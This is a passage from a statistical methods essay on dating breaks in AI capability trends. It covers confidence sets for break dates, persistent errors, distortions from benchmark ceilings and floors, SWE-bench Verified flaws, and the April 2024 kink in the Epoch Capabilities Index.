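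A break that is small in this statistical sense can still be large in practice. Elliott and Müller calculate that, with 180 quarters of American data, average growth would have to change by more than 3.5 percentage points a year for Bai's interval to be reasonably accurate.

Their own method assumes a break at each possible date in turn and tests for another break elsewhere. If the assumed date is wrong, the real break remains in the data and the test tends to find it. The confidence set contains every date for which the test finds no other break. It can consist of several separate stretches. It can also be empty, which suggests that the series has more than one break. The method is more reliable, but its confidence sets are wider. With a shift of 0.4, the set contains 78 of the 100 dates on average, so the analyst learns little about the date.

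Eo and Morley found a way to get shorter sets. They keep every date that fits nearly as well as the best one, using the likelihood ratio, which for a simple level shift is:

n × ln(SSR at the candidate date / lowest SSR)

The 95% set contains every date with a value of 7.35 or less. In theory, its average length is about 12 × noise variance / shift², a little over half the length of Bai's interval. For the eight scores, the value is 8.1 for a break after model 3 and 1.5 for a break after model 5, so the set contains only the dates after models 4 and 5. Bai's interval is symmetric, so it had to include the date after model 3 even though that date fits badly.

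We lose this precision if we allow for slopes. With two sloping lines and at least three models on each side, the break can fall only after model 3, 4 or 5, and the largest of the three values is 3.6. Using the same cut-off, which Eo and Morley did not derive for trends, we cannot exclude any of these dates.

Eo and Morley simulated a level shift of 0.4 standard deviations in 100 observations. The likelihood-ratio set contained the true date 96% of the time and had an average length of 58, compared with 77 for Elliott and Müller's set. Bai's interval contained the true date 87% of the time, compared with 70% in the table above. Eo and Morley suggest that their figure for Bai's interval may be higher because they excluded the first and last 15% of dates from the search, while Elliott and Müller excluded only a few observations.

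If a series has no break, a good method should retain every date it is allowed to consider, since none is better than another. In simulations of such series, the likelihood-ratio set did so about 92% of the time, and the other two methods only about 60% of the time. An analyst who computes an interval without first testing for a break may therefore get a fairly narrow range of dates for a break that did not occur.

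The bootstrap uses simulation instead of a formula. The analyst fits the broken trend, adds randomly redrawn residuals to it at the actual release dates, and repeats the search for the break on each artificial series. The spread of the resulting dates indicates the uncertainty. Multiplying their standard deviation by 1.96 would assume a normal distribution, which does not apply here, so it is better to use the artificial series to set the cut-off for the likelihood ratio. Each artificial series contains a break of the estimated size, so if that estimate is too large, the simulated breaks are too large as well.

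Chang and Perron (2015), in *A comparison of alternative methods to construct confidence intervals*, tested all of these approaches. They judged Elliott and Müller's by far the best at containing the true date as often as it should. But it has a serious defect when errors carry over from one observation to the next, because a larger level shift can then lengthen the confidence set until it approaches the whole sample. The other methods, including several forms of bootstrap, did not have this problem and performed similarly.

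For a benchmark history, the likelihood-ratio set looks like the best starting point because it is simple to compute and widens properly when the evidence is weak. But these simulations used at least 100 observations, and a series of 17 models is much shorter than any for which the standard cut-off has been shown to be accurate. An analyst should simulate series with the actual release dates and a known break, then check how often the set contains that break.

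### Combining several series

Dating a break in several series together can narrow the interval. In Eo and Morley's calculations, adding a second series with an equally large break at the same date halves the interval's expected length if the errors in the two series are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.3, the length falls by only about a third, because the second series partly repeats the information in the first.

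Scores on different benchmarks are mostly correlated because the benchmarks test the same models, and a model that does unusually well on one mathematics test will probably do well on another. Estimating a single break date from several series jointly also requires the break to happen at the same time in every series. If a training method improved mathematics in one season and writing in the next, the joint estimate could land between the two dates.

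### Errors that persist

So far we have assumed that the errors are independent. If they are correlated over time, so that a model above the trend tends to be followed by another above it, each model adds less new information. A short run of high scores can then look like the start of a new trend.

Bai showed how to adjust the formula for correlated errors. If each error is a share ρ of the previous one plus a new random part, the interval is (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) times as long as with independent errors, for the same amount of visible scatter. That makes it three times as long if ρ is 0.5 and nine times as long if ρ is 0.8. For a shift of two standard deviations, the interval extends about three models on each side with independent errors, and eight or nine when ρ is 0.5. A negative ρ, which means that high scores tend to follow low ones, makes the interval shorter.

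With 300 observations, an analyst can estimate ρ well enough for this correction to work, and Bai's intervals had close to 95% coverage in Eo and Morley's simulations with correlated errors. With 17 observations, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. If the true ρ is 0.5, the estimate could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so the analyst might multiply the interval's width by anything from 1.2 to 19.

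In the extreme case, errors never fade, and each score equals the previous score plus a steady gain and a random step. This is a random walk with drift. Its underlying pace never changes, but it wanders away from any straight line and can stay away for a long time. Least squares then tends to find a break where none exists, often near the middle of the sample. Econometricians call this a spurious break. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold described it in 1995, followed by Bai in 1998.

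For a random walk of 16 scores, fitting a single sloping line leaves an average SSR of 16.8, measured in units of the variance of one step. Fitting two lines, split at the middle of the series, leaves 8.0. Putting these averages into the Chow formula and multiplying by two, the number of coefficients that change, gives 13.2. That is above 11.72, the critical value in Andrews's table for a search over the middle 70% of dates, even though this calculation tests only the middle date. With 100 scores the same calculation gives 96, so the false evidence of a break is stronger in a longer series.

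The analyst could not recognize a false break from its confidence interval either. In a random walk of 100 scores without drift, the averages of the two halves typically differ by about twice the scatter within each half. If the analyst treated this difference as a level shift of two standard deviations, Bai's formula would give an interval of about three observations on each side of a break that did not happen. The formula does not apply here because the standard theory excludes random-walk errors, but a program would still print the interval.

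AI progress may well resemble a random walk more than scatter around a fixed line. A laboratory that finds a better way to prepare its training data keeps using it, so its later models start from the higher level. A delayed data centre could hold back several models in a row. But if a model scores well because its training happened to suit one benchmark, that error may vanish with the next release. Real series probably mix permanent and temporary errors, and a dozen or so points are too few to estimate the proportions.

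Harvey and Leybourne studied how to date a break when the analyst does not know how persistent the errors are. If the errors are permanent, the analyst can search the gains between successive scores instead of the scores themselves. For evenly spaced releases, a slope change then becomes a level shift in the gains, and a level shift in the scores becomes one unusually large gain. The errors no longer accumulate, but the break date is much less precise than the scores made it appear. If the average gain doubles from two points to four and individual gains have a standard deviation of two, the shift is one standard deviation. The confidence interval for the break date then extends 12 gains on each side, which is more than most frontier series have.

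### What the record filter adds

A frontier series keeps only record scores, so it favours lucky ones. This also makes its errors dependent, even if the errors in the original scores were independent. To beat a lucky record, a model must be considerably better or lucky as well, so lucky records tend to follow each other. Keeping only records also removes unlucky scores, so the remaining points lie closer to a smooth curve than the full set of measurements does. An analyst who estimates the noise from those points will usually underestimate it, and so get too short an interval for the break date.

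Keeping only record scores can produce a break on its own. If 100 models have exactly equal ability and their scores differ only through independent errors, about five of them set records on average, and half of those records come from the first seven models. A chart of the records rises quickly and then flattens, so a search for breaks would put a date on a slowdown even though ability never changed.

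A change in the number of models tested can have the opposite effect. The best of two equally able models scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above their true level, and the best of ten scores 1.54 above it. If laboratories went from two comparable releases per quarter to ten, the quarter's best score would rise by about one standard deviation with no improvement in ability. Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about three points to either side, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the artificial rise would be about 1.8 points if the errors were independent. This is small compared with a year of progress on the ECI, but it matters more when the suspected level shift is only a few points.

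A simulation can easily include both effects if it starts with all the models. It should generate a steady trend in ability, add errors to every model's score, select the records, and then search for a break. Simulating the 17 records directly would leave out the dependence that the selection creates.

### Errors in the scores

Bai's formula needs no separate correction for independent measurement errors because they are already part of the scatter around the trend. They widen the confidence interval, and retesting models can narrow it again. Errors shared by a group of models are a more serious problem because collecting more scores under the same procedure does not average them out. For example, if evaluators start giving models more attempts at each question, every later score might rise by three points. The series then has a real level shift, which least squares will date correctly, but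 the change in test procedure caused it.

An error shared by many models' scores affects the estimated date of a break only if it applies to just part of the series. METR re-estimated fewer than half of its earlier models for *Time Horizon 1.1*, so a series that combines the new estimates with old ones for the remaining models could contain a small artificial step. An index estimated from many benchmarks can have the same problem if older and newer models took mostly different tests, because an error in linking the tests would shift the newer models' scores relative to the older ones.

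A better simulation redraws the underlying benchmark results, estimates the entire index again and repeats the search for the break. Drawing each model's score at random from its own published interval is not enough, because it treats all the errors as independent and misses errors that shift a whole group of models' scores together. If the release date of an important model is in doubt, the simulation needs to vary that date too.

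### Dates chosen by eye

The Chow test is invalid for a date chosen because the chart bends there, but the mistake is easy to miss when the date belongs to a real event. An analyst may notice a bend, recall an event from about that time and test the event's date as if it had been chosen without looking at the data. There may also have been many events to choose from. If the bend had appeared six months later, the analyst could have attributed it to a different model release.

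Even when a break is real, a significant result on this test is only weak evidence for the date tested. With flat levels, the F-statistics for the eight scores are 10.7 for a break after model 3, 39.9 after model 4 and 31.9 after model 5. All three exceed 5.99, the 5% threshold for a date fixed in advance. Three analysts with different explanations could each test their own date and report a significant result. The test compares a break at the chosen date with no break anywhere, so it can give a significant result whenever a break lies near that date.

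To compare explanations for a jump, analysts would have to check which of the explanations' dates fall inside the confidence set. An analyst who wants to treat a date as known should choose both the date and the form of the trend before seeing the scores. When the scores are already public, the closest substitute is to fix the date from one benchmark and test it on models or tasks that weren't used to choose it.

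## A break created by a benchmark's ceiling

A benchmark's ceiling can also create a break when the pace of AI progress hasn't changed. Most scores are percentages, so steadily improving models gain fewer points per year as their scores near 100%, and a search that fits only straight lines will place a break where the curve bends.

### Steady progress on a curved scale

Suppose that the best model's capability rises by one unit a year and that its score follows the logistic curve:

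score = 100 / (1 + exp(−capability))

The curve is S-shaped, steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues use the same shape to relate capability to benchmark scores.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score (%) | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 98.2 |

A single line through the six scores leaves an SSR of about 330. Two lines, with the break after year 3, reduce it to about 3. The slope falls from 23.1 points a year to about 5, a slope ratio of 0.22. The F-statistic is 109, against a 5% threshold of 19. That threshold needs no correction for searching over break dates, because only this split leaves three scores on each side. An analyst would report that progress slowed by more than three-quarters, although capability rose by one unit every year.

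At a score of p percent, the curve rises by p × (100 − p) / 100 points per unit of capability, which is 25 points at 50%, 9 points at 90% and about 1 point at 99%. A benchmark of this kind has many questions of medium difficulty and few very hard ones, so equal gains in capability bring fewer new correct answers as the score nears 100%.

The logit undoes the curve. For a score written as a fraction p, it is:

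logit = ln(p / (1 − p))

It gives −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the six scores. A single straight line fits these values perfectly, so there is no break.

Near the ceiling, the logit is almost the same as ln(1 / error rate), so its slope shows how fast the error rate is shrinking. Between years 5 and 6 the score rises by only 2.9 points, but the error rate falls from 4.7% to 1.8%. Whether that counts as slow progress depends on how the model is used. The difference would hardly be noticeable over ten tasks, but over a million it would mean about 29,000 fewer failures.

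*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a laboratory that spends ever more on training with one whose budget stays fixed. The gap between them must eventually shrink to nothing on any score that has an upper limit and never falls with more computing power, but it can keep growing on the logarithm of the error rate, which has no such limit. The paper also argues that if a correct answer requires a long run of correct steps, ln(1 / error rate) should rise steadily, in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.

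### The opposite error at the floor

If the same steady progress starts earlier, with capability rising from −4 to 1, the scores are 1.8, 4.7, 11.9, 26.9, 50.0 and 73.1. The SSRs are the same as before because the curve is symmetrical, but the slope now rises from about 5 points a year to 23.1, so the pace appears to have more than quadrupled.

These two series could come from the same models over the same six years if one benchmark were three units of capability harder than the other. Progress on the easier benchmark would slow sharply after year 3, while progress on the harder one would accelerate sharply at the same date. An analyst who had only one of the series would look for a cause of the break in it.

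Benchmark designers want tests that will last, so early scores on a new benchmark are often near the floor. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ operations barely beat random guessing on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Steady growth in compute would therefore produce a flat stretch in scores followed by a climb.

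Guessing also raises the floor to about 25% on GPQA Diamond, because each question has four options, and a plain logit doesn't allow for this. If we rescale the six scores above to the range from 25% to 100%, they run from 26.3% to 79.8%. Their logits rise by 0.18 a year over the first three years and 0.78 a year over the last three, again more than a fourfold acceleration. Measuring from the guessing level, with ln((p − 0.25) / (1 − p)), corrects for this.

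But real scores can be lower than that. Epoch AI reports averages of 13% to 15% for three early open models that did not put their answers in the required format. The adjusted logit is undefined for such scores. A later model could also gain ten points just by learning to format its answers.

### How soon benchmarks saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

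The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models divided by the gap's standard error. A value near 1 means that the leading scores are within the margin of error of one another. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had already reached 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the rise with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, although only four of the benchmarks were private.

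The index has two weaknesses for our purpose. It does not include the distance to the ceiling, so a tight cluster at 40% can score as high as one at 95%, and the 29 may include benchmarks that have merely stagnated. It also treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to stop very large tests from dominating. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full n, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The proportion of saturated benchmarks is therefore much less certain than their ranking.

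*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) used a simpler definition, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80%. By that measure, 27 benchmarks were saturated and 25 were not, and models had passed the threshold on nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but 80% is early for an ideal test, because the logistic curve is still rising there at about two-thirds of its fastest rate.

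GPQA Diamond is saturated by either definition. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45% in September 2026, with third place 0.75 points behind, a difference of one and a half questions. Vals AI no longer tests new models on it. Scores could not have kept rising at their earlier pace. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, as quoted in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), reported a rise of 48.9 points in one year, and at that rate the top score would go from 95.45% to 100% in about five weeks.

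### SWE-bench Verified on the raw and logit scales

Score gains on GPQA Diamond had to slow down on the raw scale. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, is a harder case because its scores levelled off well below 100%. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it was not given.

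The AI Index reported a one-year gain of 67.3 points on SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the record then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, a rate of 12 points a year. On the raw scale, the later rate was 0.18 times the earlier one.

This slowdown also appears on the logit scale. The logit rises by 0.35 from 74.9% to 80.9%, or 0.70 a year. The earlier gain was 67.3 points, and a gain of that size covers the least distance on the logit scale when it is centred on 50%. The earlier pace was therefore at least 3.27 a year, and the later pace was at most 0.21 times the earlier one. A break would fall between the same two periods on either scale, but two figures are not enough to date it more closely.

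The plain logit assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, which is false if some of the tests reject correct answers. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid. OpenAI later reviewed 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem, and OpenAI found 59.4% of them seriously flawed. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three separate faults, but the description mentioned only one.

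The benchmark has about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the total. If none of them could be solved, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the February record. To allow for a ceiling L, we replace 1 − p in the logit with L − p.

| Assumed ceiling | Earlier pace, logits a year (minimum) | Pace to February 2026, logits a year | Slope ratio (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.27 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
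| 95% | 3.54 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 3.87 | 1.17 | 0.30 |
| 83.6% | 4.45 | 2.49 | 0.56 |

With the lowest ceiling, the estimated recent pace is three and a half times as fast as with the plain logit. Every row still shows a slowdown, but part of it may come from a change of test. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove faulty problems that had held scores down on the original SWE-bench. If the AI Index's first score came from the original version, some of the 67.3-point gain came from removing those problems.

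The ceiling was not fixed either, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its chain of thought for one of them reproduced the name of a required parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, which shows that they had been trained on this material. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain in the record. Scores in such a series can flatten when models reach the limit of what is solvable, then rise again because models have memorised details of the remaining problems.

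### Where the logit fails

Allowing for a lower ceiling matters even when few questions are faulty. Suppose the answer key were wrong for 5% of the questions in our six-score example, so that every score fell to 95% of its previous value. The plain logit would then rise by 0.95 a year over the first three years and by 0.50 over the last three, making steady progress appear to slow by almost half.

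Setting the ceiling too low reverses the error. With a ceiling of 94% instead of 95%, the final year's gain looks like 1.6 units instead of one. Estimating the ceiling from the scores is also risky. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a logistic curve to eight record scores on GPQA Diamond up to the end of 2025 and put the ceiling at 92%. The top model on Vals AI's list, from February 2026, scored three points above that ceiling. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the best-fitting curve in the same study levelled off at 104%.

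Krakauer's comparison of curves also shows how hard it is to choose between curves using a short series. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic curve had a much lower AIC than a straight line (16.7 against 29.6, where lower is better), but it has four parameters and was fitted to only eight scores. The standard correction for small samples adds 30 to its AIC and only 6 to the line's, which puts the line ahead.

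The logit also magnifies noise near the ceiling. Epoch AI published standard errors for its own GPQA Diamond tests, and dividing each by p × (1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction, gives the approximate error on the logit scale.

| Model | Score | Standard error, points | Logit | Standard error, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 51.3% | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3 | 70.7% | 2.7 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
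| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 2.6 | 1.72 | 0.20 |

The raw error hardly changes, but the logit error nearly doubles. At 95.45%, one more correct answer raises the logit by 0.12, about six times as much as at 50%, and a perfect score has an infinite logit. An ordinary break search weights every point equally, so the noisiest scores, usually the latest, could create a break near the end of the series. Giving those scores less weight, or fitting the S-curve directly to the raw scores, is better.

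A more basic difficulty is that the true curve may not be logistic. Fogelson and colleagues' argument about long runs of correct steps leads to a different S-curve, the Gompertz, which rises from its floor more abruptly than it approaches its ceiling. Krakauer found the two curves almost tied on GPQA Diamond, with AICs of 16.7 and 16.8. Yet if scores followed the Gompertz curve exp(−exp(−capability)) and capability again rose steadily from −1 to 4, the logit transformation would itself create a slowdown, with the logit rising by 1.73 a year in the first half and 1.03 in the second.

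Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as their S-curve. If the straight line is the true shape, steady progress from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points has no break on the raw scale, but its last step is twice as large as its first on the logit scale. An analyst should therefore be wary of any break that appears on only one scale.

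### Dropping scores and joining benchmarks

A simpler remedy is to discard scores near the floor and ceiling, as Ho and colleagues did in their simulations by keeping only scores between 5% and 95%. On a single benchmark, this leaves very few scores. A cut-off of 90% would keep four of our six, too few to put three on each side of a break. Some of the bend would also remain, because the gains between those four scores are 23, 23 and 15 points.

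Selecting by score also introduces a bias. If several models' true level is 90%, a rule that discards scores above 90% keeps the unlucky results and drops the lucky ones, which pulls down the end of the trend. A rule that discards low scores near the floor has the opposite effect and pulls up the beginning. Both make progress look slower. Running each test twice would help, because the analyst could use one run to decide which models to keep and the other to fit the trend.

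Joining benchmarks of different difficulty, as the ECI does, makes fuller use of the data. The average of the two invented tests, one three units harder than the other, shows why this works:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Harder test | 1.8 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Average | 14.3 | 27.4 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 72.6 | 85.7 |

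The opposite bends in the two tests' scores almost cancel, so their average rises by 13 to 15 points every year. A plain average still saturates once both tests do. Ho and colleagues instead estimate each benchmark's difficulty and how quickly scores rise on it, so that harder tests can measure progress once easier ones saturate.

Ho and colleagues' index assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100% on every benchmark, although they acknowledge that guessing and faulty questions narrow the range. A benchmark with an unrecognised ceiling of 90% would make the strongest models seem weaker than they are. They also think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most models still score close to zero. A model that did well on one of these would receive too much credit, and progress could seem to accelerate as a result.

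Any joined index also needs some tests that the best models have not mastered, just as METR's time horizon needs enough long tasks.

### Separating saturation from a real slowdown

A ceiling slows progress on different benchmarks at similar scores but at different dates, since models reach the top of an easy test first, whereas a general slowdown affects them all at the same date, whatever their scores. The most useful check is therefore to compare harder tests of the same skill. If scores on those tests keep rising steadily on both scales while scores on the easy test flatten, saturation is the likelier explanation. A sudden acceleration on a harder test is less informative because models may only be starting to score above its floor.

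The harder tests need checking too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified after finding flaws in about 30% of the tasks. If models could solve none of the flawed tasks, scores would level off near 70%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The changelog for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed across all tiers. Comparing the same models' scores before and after these changes would show how much the faulty questions had lowered them.

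Another check is to track the gap between a company's large and small models released together. If they always differ by one unit in capability, the logistic curve puts them 23 points apart when the larger scores 73% and only 3 points apart when it scores 98%. If the gap shrinks on the raw scale but stays constant on the logit scale, the ceiling explains the change. If the gap stays wide while both models stop improving, that suggests a real slowdown. This check works only if the company has not changed how it makes its small models.

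The analyst should also check for changes in the test procedure. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the software that lets models work on the problems, and higher limits on how much text they can process. Scores rose significantly. Epoch AI retested important models and by default shows only results from the new version, so the upgrade doesn't appear as a level shift.

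Finally, someone has to read the wrong answers, as OpenAI's reviewers did for SWE-bench Verified. The ECI rose by 24 points between August 2025 and November 2026, so any real slowdown behind the SWE-bench figures was either brief or limited to the kind of programming SWE-bench tests.

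## The April 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The faster pace is well supported, but the date and the slower pace before it depend on a few scores from 2021 to 2024.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

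score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steeper when the questions are more similar in difficulty.

Models evaluated on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose that two benchmarks have a slope of 1, and that one model scores 73.1% on the easier and 26.9% on the harder. These scores are one unit above and one unit below the 50% point, so the benchmarks differ in difficulty by two units. If an old model scores 50% on the easier benchmark and a new model scores 50% on the harder one, the new model is two units more capable, even though the two were never evaluated on the same benchmark.

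A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with three or fewer results. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The benchmark scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, while Epoch AI fixes the capability scores of two models. Neither choice can create or move a break, because shifting or stretching the vertical axis does not change the best date or the slope ratio. The S-shaped curve matters more, since it determines how many units a rise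 from 80% to 90% represents.

Epoch AI has changed the index since the break analysis. It now rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and the index includes METR's time horizons, which it did not use at launch. Breaks in both the current index and the time horizons are therefore not independent findings.

### Epoch AI's search

The index normally starts in 2023 because earlier models have few benchmark results. For this analysis, Epoch AI went back to December 2021 and accepted older models with three results instead of four, although every record-setter had at least four. Refitting the index with the extra models hardly changed the rankings. The largest move was five places. The 149 models included 17 record-setters:

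| Model | Release | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 Dec 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 |
| GLaM | 13 Dec 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1–116.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 Jan 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9–127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 Mar 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3–131.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7–129.5 |
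| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.3 | 117.9–130.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | 125.2–134.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.4 | 130.8–138.0 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 Apr 2025 | 144.0 | 141.1–146.3 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 148.8 | 146.9–153.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.0–152.5 |
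| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

Epoch AI fitted joined lines at each of 5,000 candidate dates, excluding the first and last tenth of the range. The SSR was smallest at 8 April 2024, where the slope ratio was 1.85.

A single line through the 17 points has an SSR of 237, and the two joined lines have an SSR of 138. Epoch AI's version of BIC, which is the earlier formula multiplied by the number of observations, falls from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts this drop into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the kinked model would be 5.7 times as likely as the single line if both were equally likely beforehand. It also drew 2,000 random samples from the frontier points, with repeats allowed, and the kinked model had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. That percentage is probably too high, because repeated points make a sample look more informative than it is.

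The same SSRs give an F-statistic of 10.0 for the change of slope. In Andrews's table, the 5% threshold is 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of dates and 9.71 for the middle 90%, and Epoch AI searched about 80%. The evidence for a kink is moderate, because the statistic only just passes and Andrews did not derive the table for trends or for 17 observations.

### The standstill after GPT-4

The frontier rose by only 1.5 points in the almost 13 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 5.1 points in the 45 days to Gemini 1.5 Pro. If we fit a single line to all the models, GPT-4 lies four points above it and GPT-4 Turbo lies six points below it, further below than any other model. Two connected lines fit best if they meet at a model that far below the single line, so the best-fitting break date is within a day of GPT-4 Turbo's release.

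Refitting the 17 points with the kink at other dates shows how much the date matters.

| Date of the kink | SSR | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 (GPT-4) | 216 | 7.7 | 12.4 |
| 1 Sep 2023 | 176 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 29 Feb 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) | 141 | 8.1 | 15.2 |
| 8 Apr 2024 | 138 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| 24 May 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 141 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| 12 Sep 2024 (o1-preview) | 159 | 9.1 | 16.8 |
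| 17 Dec 2024 (o1) | 181 | 9.6 | 17.8 |

The SSR is nearly the same for any kink placed between late February and late May 2024, so the data do not narrow the date to a particular month in that period. The slope ratio is more stable than the date, staying between 1.8 and 2.0 for every kink in the table except the one at GPT-4.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Epoch AI computed it by repeatedly sampling the models at random with replacement, rebuilding the frontier and searching for the break again. Any given model is missing from about 37% of such samples, and the frontier is quite different without GPT-4, which helps explain why the interval starts so early. The 90% interval for the slope ratio is 1.3 to 3.1.

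The interval ends 24 days before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, but this gap is too small to rule out reasoning models as a cause. A likelihood-ratio interval, which runs from about November 2023 to the end of September 2024, includes the release. A kink on the release date gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 17 × ln(159/138), or 2.4, which is below 2.7, the usual 90% cut-off for a quantity that changes the fit smoothly. Both intervals treat the scores as exact and ignore errors that persist from one model to the next, so both are probably too narrow.

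Epoch AI later revised the score of the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to only 127.2, which removes the sudden rise that followed GPT-4o. If we replace that point with the next record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 in June, the best-fitting kink moves to 13 May 2024. The standstill affects the date more than the rise that ended it does.

### What the early scores contribute

More than three-quarters of the SSR at the best kink comes from the first five models. Four of them appeared within 14 weeks, so we can learn from them roughly how capable AI was around the start of 2022, but almost nothing about how fast it was improving. The slope before the break depends mainly on how far these early models score below GPT-4 and its successors.

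Three of those four scores are also the least certain in the series. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG spans 33 points, compared with seven for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023 but reports that leaving those models out would not substantially change its conclusions. The table below shows the results of refitting the frontier in several ways to test this. The kink stays at 8 April 2024 in every row except the last.

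| Treatment of the data | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's fit | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| The four earliest scores lowered by ten points | 12.8 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Models from 2023 onwards | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 onwards | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| Separate lines, divided after GPT-4 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 1.1 |

Lowering the four earliest scores by ten points keeps each inside its published interval but removes most of the acceleration. All four could easily share such an error, since they depend on a similar set of old benchmarks.

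The third and fourth rows differ by a single model. If we drop everything before 2023, the first record-setter becomes Meta's LLaMA-65B, which scored 109.0 in February 2023, almost ten points below GPT-3.5's score a year earlier. GPT-4 beat it by 17 points within three weeks, and this artificial leap makes the old pace look fast. When Epoch AI updated its analysis in September 2026, it started the series with GPT-4, which it judged to be the first true frontier model in the standard data. The old pace then looks very slow, because the series starts at the beginning of the standstill.

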